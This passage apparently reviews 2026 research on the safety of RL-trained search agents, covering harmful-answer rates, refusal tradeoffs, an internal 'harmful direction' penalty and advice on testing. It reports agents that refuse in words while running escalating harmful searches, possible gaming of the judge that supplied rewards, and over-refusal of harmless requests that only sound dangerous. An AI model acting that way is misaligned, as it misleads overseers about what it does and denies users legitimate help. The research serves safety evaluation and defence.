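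Trained with PPO and the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers to 2.2% of requests in RRB, 0.2% in StrongREJECT and 1.9% in WildTeaming. Its accuracy on ordinary questions matched or slightly exceeded that of the agent trained only for correct answers. The 3-billion-parameter agent improved less and still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildTeaming requests.

The model that judged these tests also supplied the training rewards, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human labels more often, and when it judged the 7-billion-parameter agent, the harmful shares rose to 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7%. These were still far below the 34.5%, 40.6% and 91.5% it found for the agent trained only for correct answers.

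Much of the improvement came with less frequent searching. The agent searched on 4.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 68.6% for the agent trained only for correct answers. It also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, 12.1% instead of 1.0%. Without the usefulness score, it refused 27.3% of them.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) makes refusal one of the agent's explicit actions. The agent plans, checks the plan for safety, and then acts or refuses. Its training reward comes from comparing pairs of rollouts. The paper reports up to 50% less harmful behaviour with no loss on harmless tasks.

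Safety training by imitation can reduce an agent's capabilities much more. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such method cut a Qwen3-4B model's score on a test of multi-step tool use from 64% to 17%.

### Refusing in words while searching for harm

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the searches. They used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They rewarded the models mainly for correct answers, and slightly for correct format and for retrieving a passage that contained the answer. A judge model then rated refusals, answers and individual queries, with 100 as the safest score.

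The smallest Qwen model seemed almost unaffected by training when judged by its refusals alone. Its refusal score was 92.5 with a local copy of Wikipedia, compared with 91.8 for the original, and 91.1 with live web search, compared with 95.8.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for the safety of its search queries. With web search, 57.1% of the trained Llama model's queries were harmful. Both results come from ordinary tests, with no attempt to get around refusal.

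The researchers also tested a stress condition in which the model starts searching before it can decline. The trained models often ran several harmful searches in a row, each more specific than the last. Their queries also stayed closer to the original request. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.86.

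Yang and colleagues report that query safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the original models, but their detailed results don't support that comparison. The Qwen figure matches the fall in the trained model's own score, from 72.3 to 22.7, when the stress condition was added, so it combines the effects of training and stress.

The original Qwen model scored 37.0 under stress. With PPO and local search, the trained model scored between 22.7 and 46.0, depending on the version of the condition, and averaged about 33. These figures may not cover the same versions, but they suggest that training accounts for only a small part of the 68.6%. Still, the trained Qwen model's queries were less safe than the original's in each of the first five searches, which is evidence that training made things worse.

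Models without this kind of training can also refuse and search at the same time. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of their calls in response to harmful requests. Training models to refuse in writing reduced harmful calls in some cases but did not eliminate them.

### The internal shift and a penalty against it

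A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that separates harmful searches from harmless ones:

$$d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\left\|\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}\right\|}.$$

The two averages come from the original model's hidden states at the point where a query begins. The product $h \cdot d$ measures how far a state $h$ lies in the harmful direction. After 200 steps of GRPO training, the models' states under stress lay about 2.5 times as far in that direction as the original's.

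To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the original Qwen model's hidden states along it. Query safety under stress rose from 36.1 to 64.5, often because the model added a phrase about legal consequences or ethics. Safety rose even though the paper's definition makes this a shift towards the harmful end, so its formulas may use inconsistent signs. In Qwen, the direction was almost unrelated to the one associated with refusal, which may explain how a model can decline in words and still write a harmful query.

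The researchers then used the direction to adjust the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 16\,\max(0,\; h \cdot d).$$

$h$ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the rollout up to the start of a query, so the penalty depends on the text before the query, not the query itself. The penalty added only 0.3% to the computation in each training step and required no harmful training examples. About 10% of Qwen's harmless queries fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average $h \cdot d$ of about 0.04. This gives a penalty of 0.64, nearly two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer.

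After 200 steps, the Qwen model trained with the penalty scored 39.7 for query safety under stress, and the Llama model scored 24.8. The original models had scored 37.0 and 22.5, so the penalty restored safety to its original level, which was already low. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. Without a reward for correct answers, the penalty failed, and the model either stopped searching or wrote a meaningless placeholder as its query.

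A control with a random direction brought no improvement, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because $h \cdot d$ was never positive for that direction, so the penalty was always zero. A better control would use an unrelated direction that produces penalties of similar size. The researchers also tested the remedy only under the stress condition that revealed the problem, so it may not work against other ways of getting past refusal.

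### What to test before and after training

A developer can start by giving the same harmful requests to the original and trained models, each with and without the search tool. Comparing the models without the tool shows whether training has made the model less likely to refuse in ordinary conversation, and comparing them with it shows how they differ as search agents. Any stress condition has to be identical for both models.

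The tests should score written refusals, individual queries and final answers separately. Scoring only refusals would have missed the unsafe queries of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scoring only tool use can be just as misleading. When tested with the web-page tool, Mistral-7B used it for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from memory.

The developer also needs to test the agent on harmless requests, including ones that require search and ones that only sound dangerous. An agent that never searches would make no harmful queries, but it would be useless. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark that measures both legitimate work completed and harm blocked, found no agent that was consistently good at both.

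Any remedy needs to go through the same tests again, with requests and stress conditions that were not used to design it. People, or a model that supplied no training rewards, should do at least some of the grading. When Yang and colleagues checked 100 requests, people gave the answers an average safety score of 70, compared with 75 from the judge model. Training runs should also be repeated, since these researchers ran each of their 16 configurations only once.

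Both studies of search training used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and neither tested a commercial product with its own safeguards. A deployed system might block the model's harmful search queries or stop its answer before it reaches the user. Developers therefore need to test the complete product as well as the model, with safeguards on and off, to find out how much of the product's safety depends on them.
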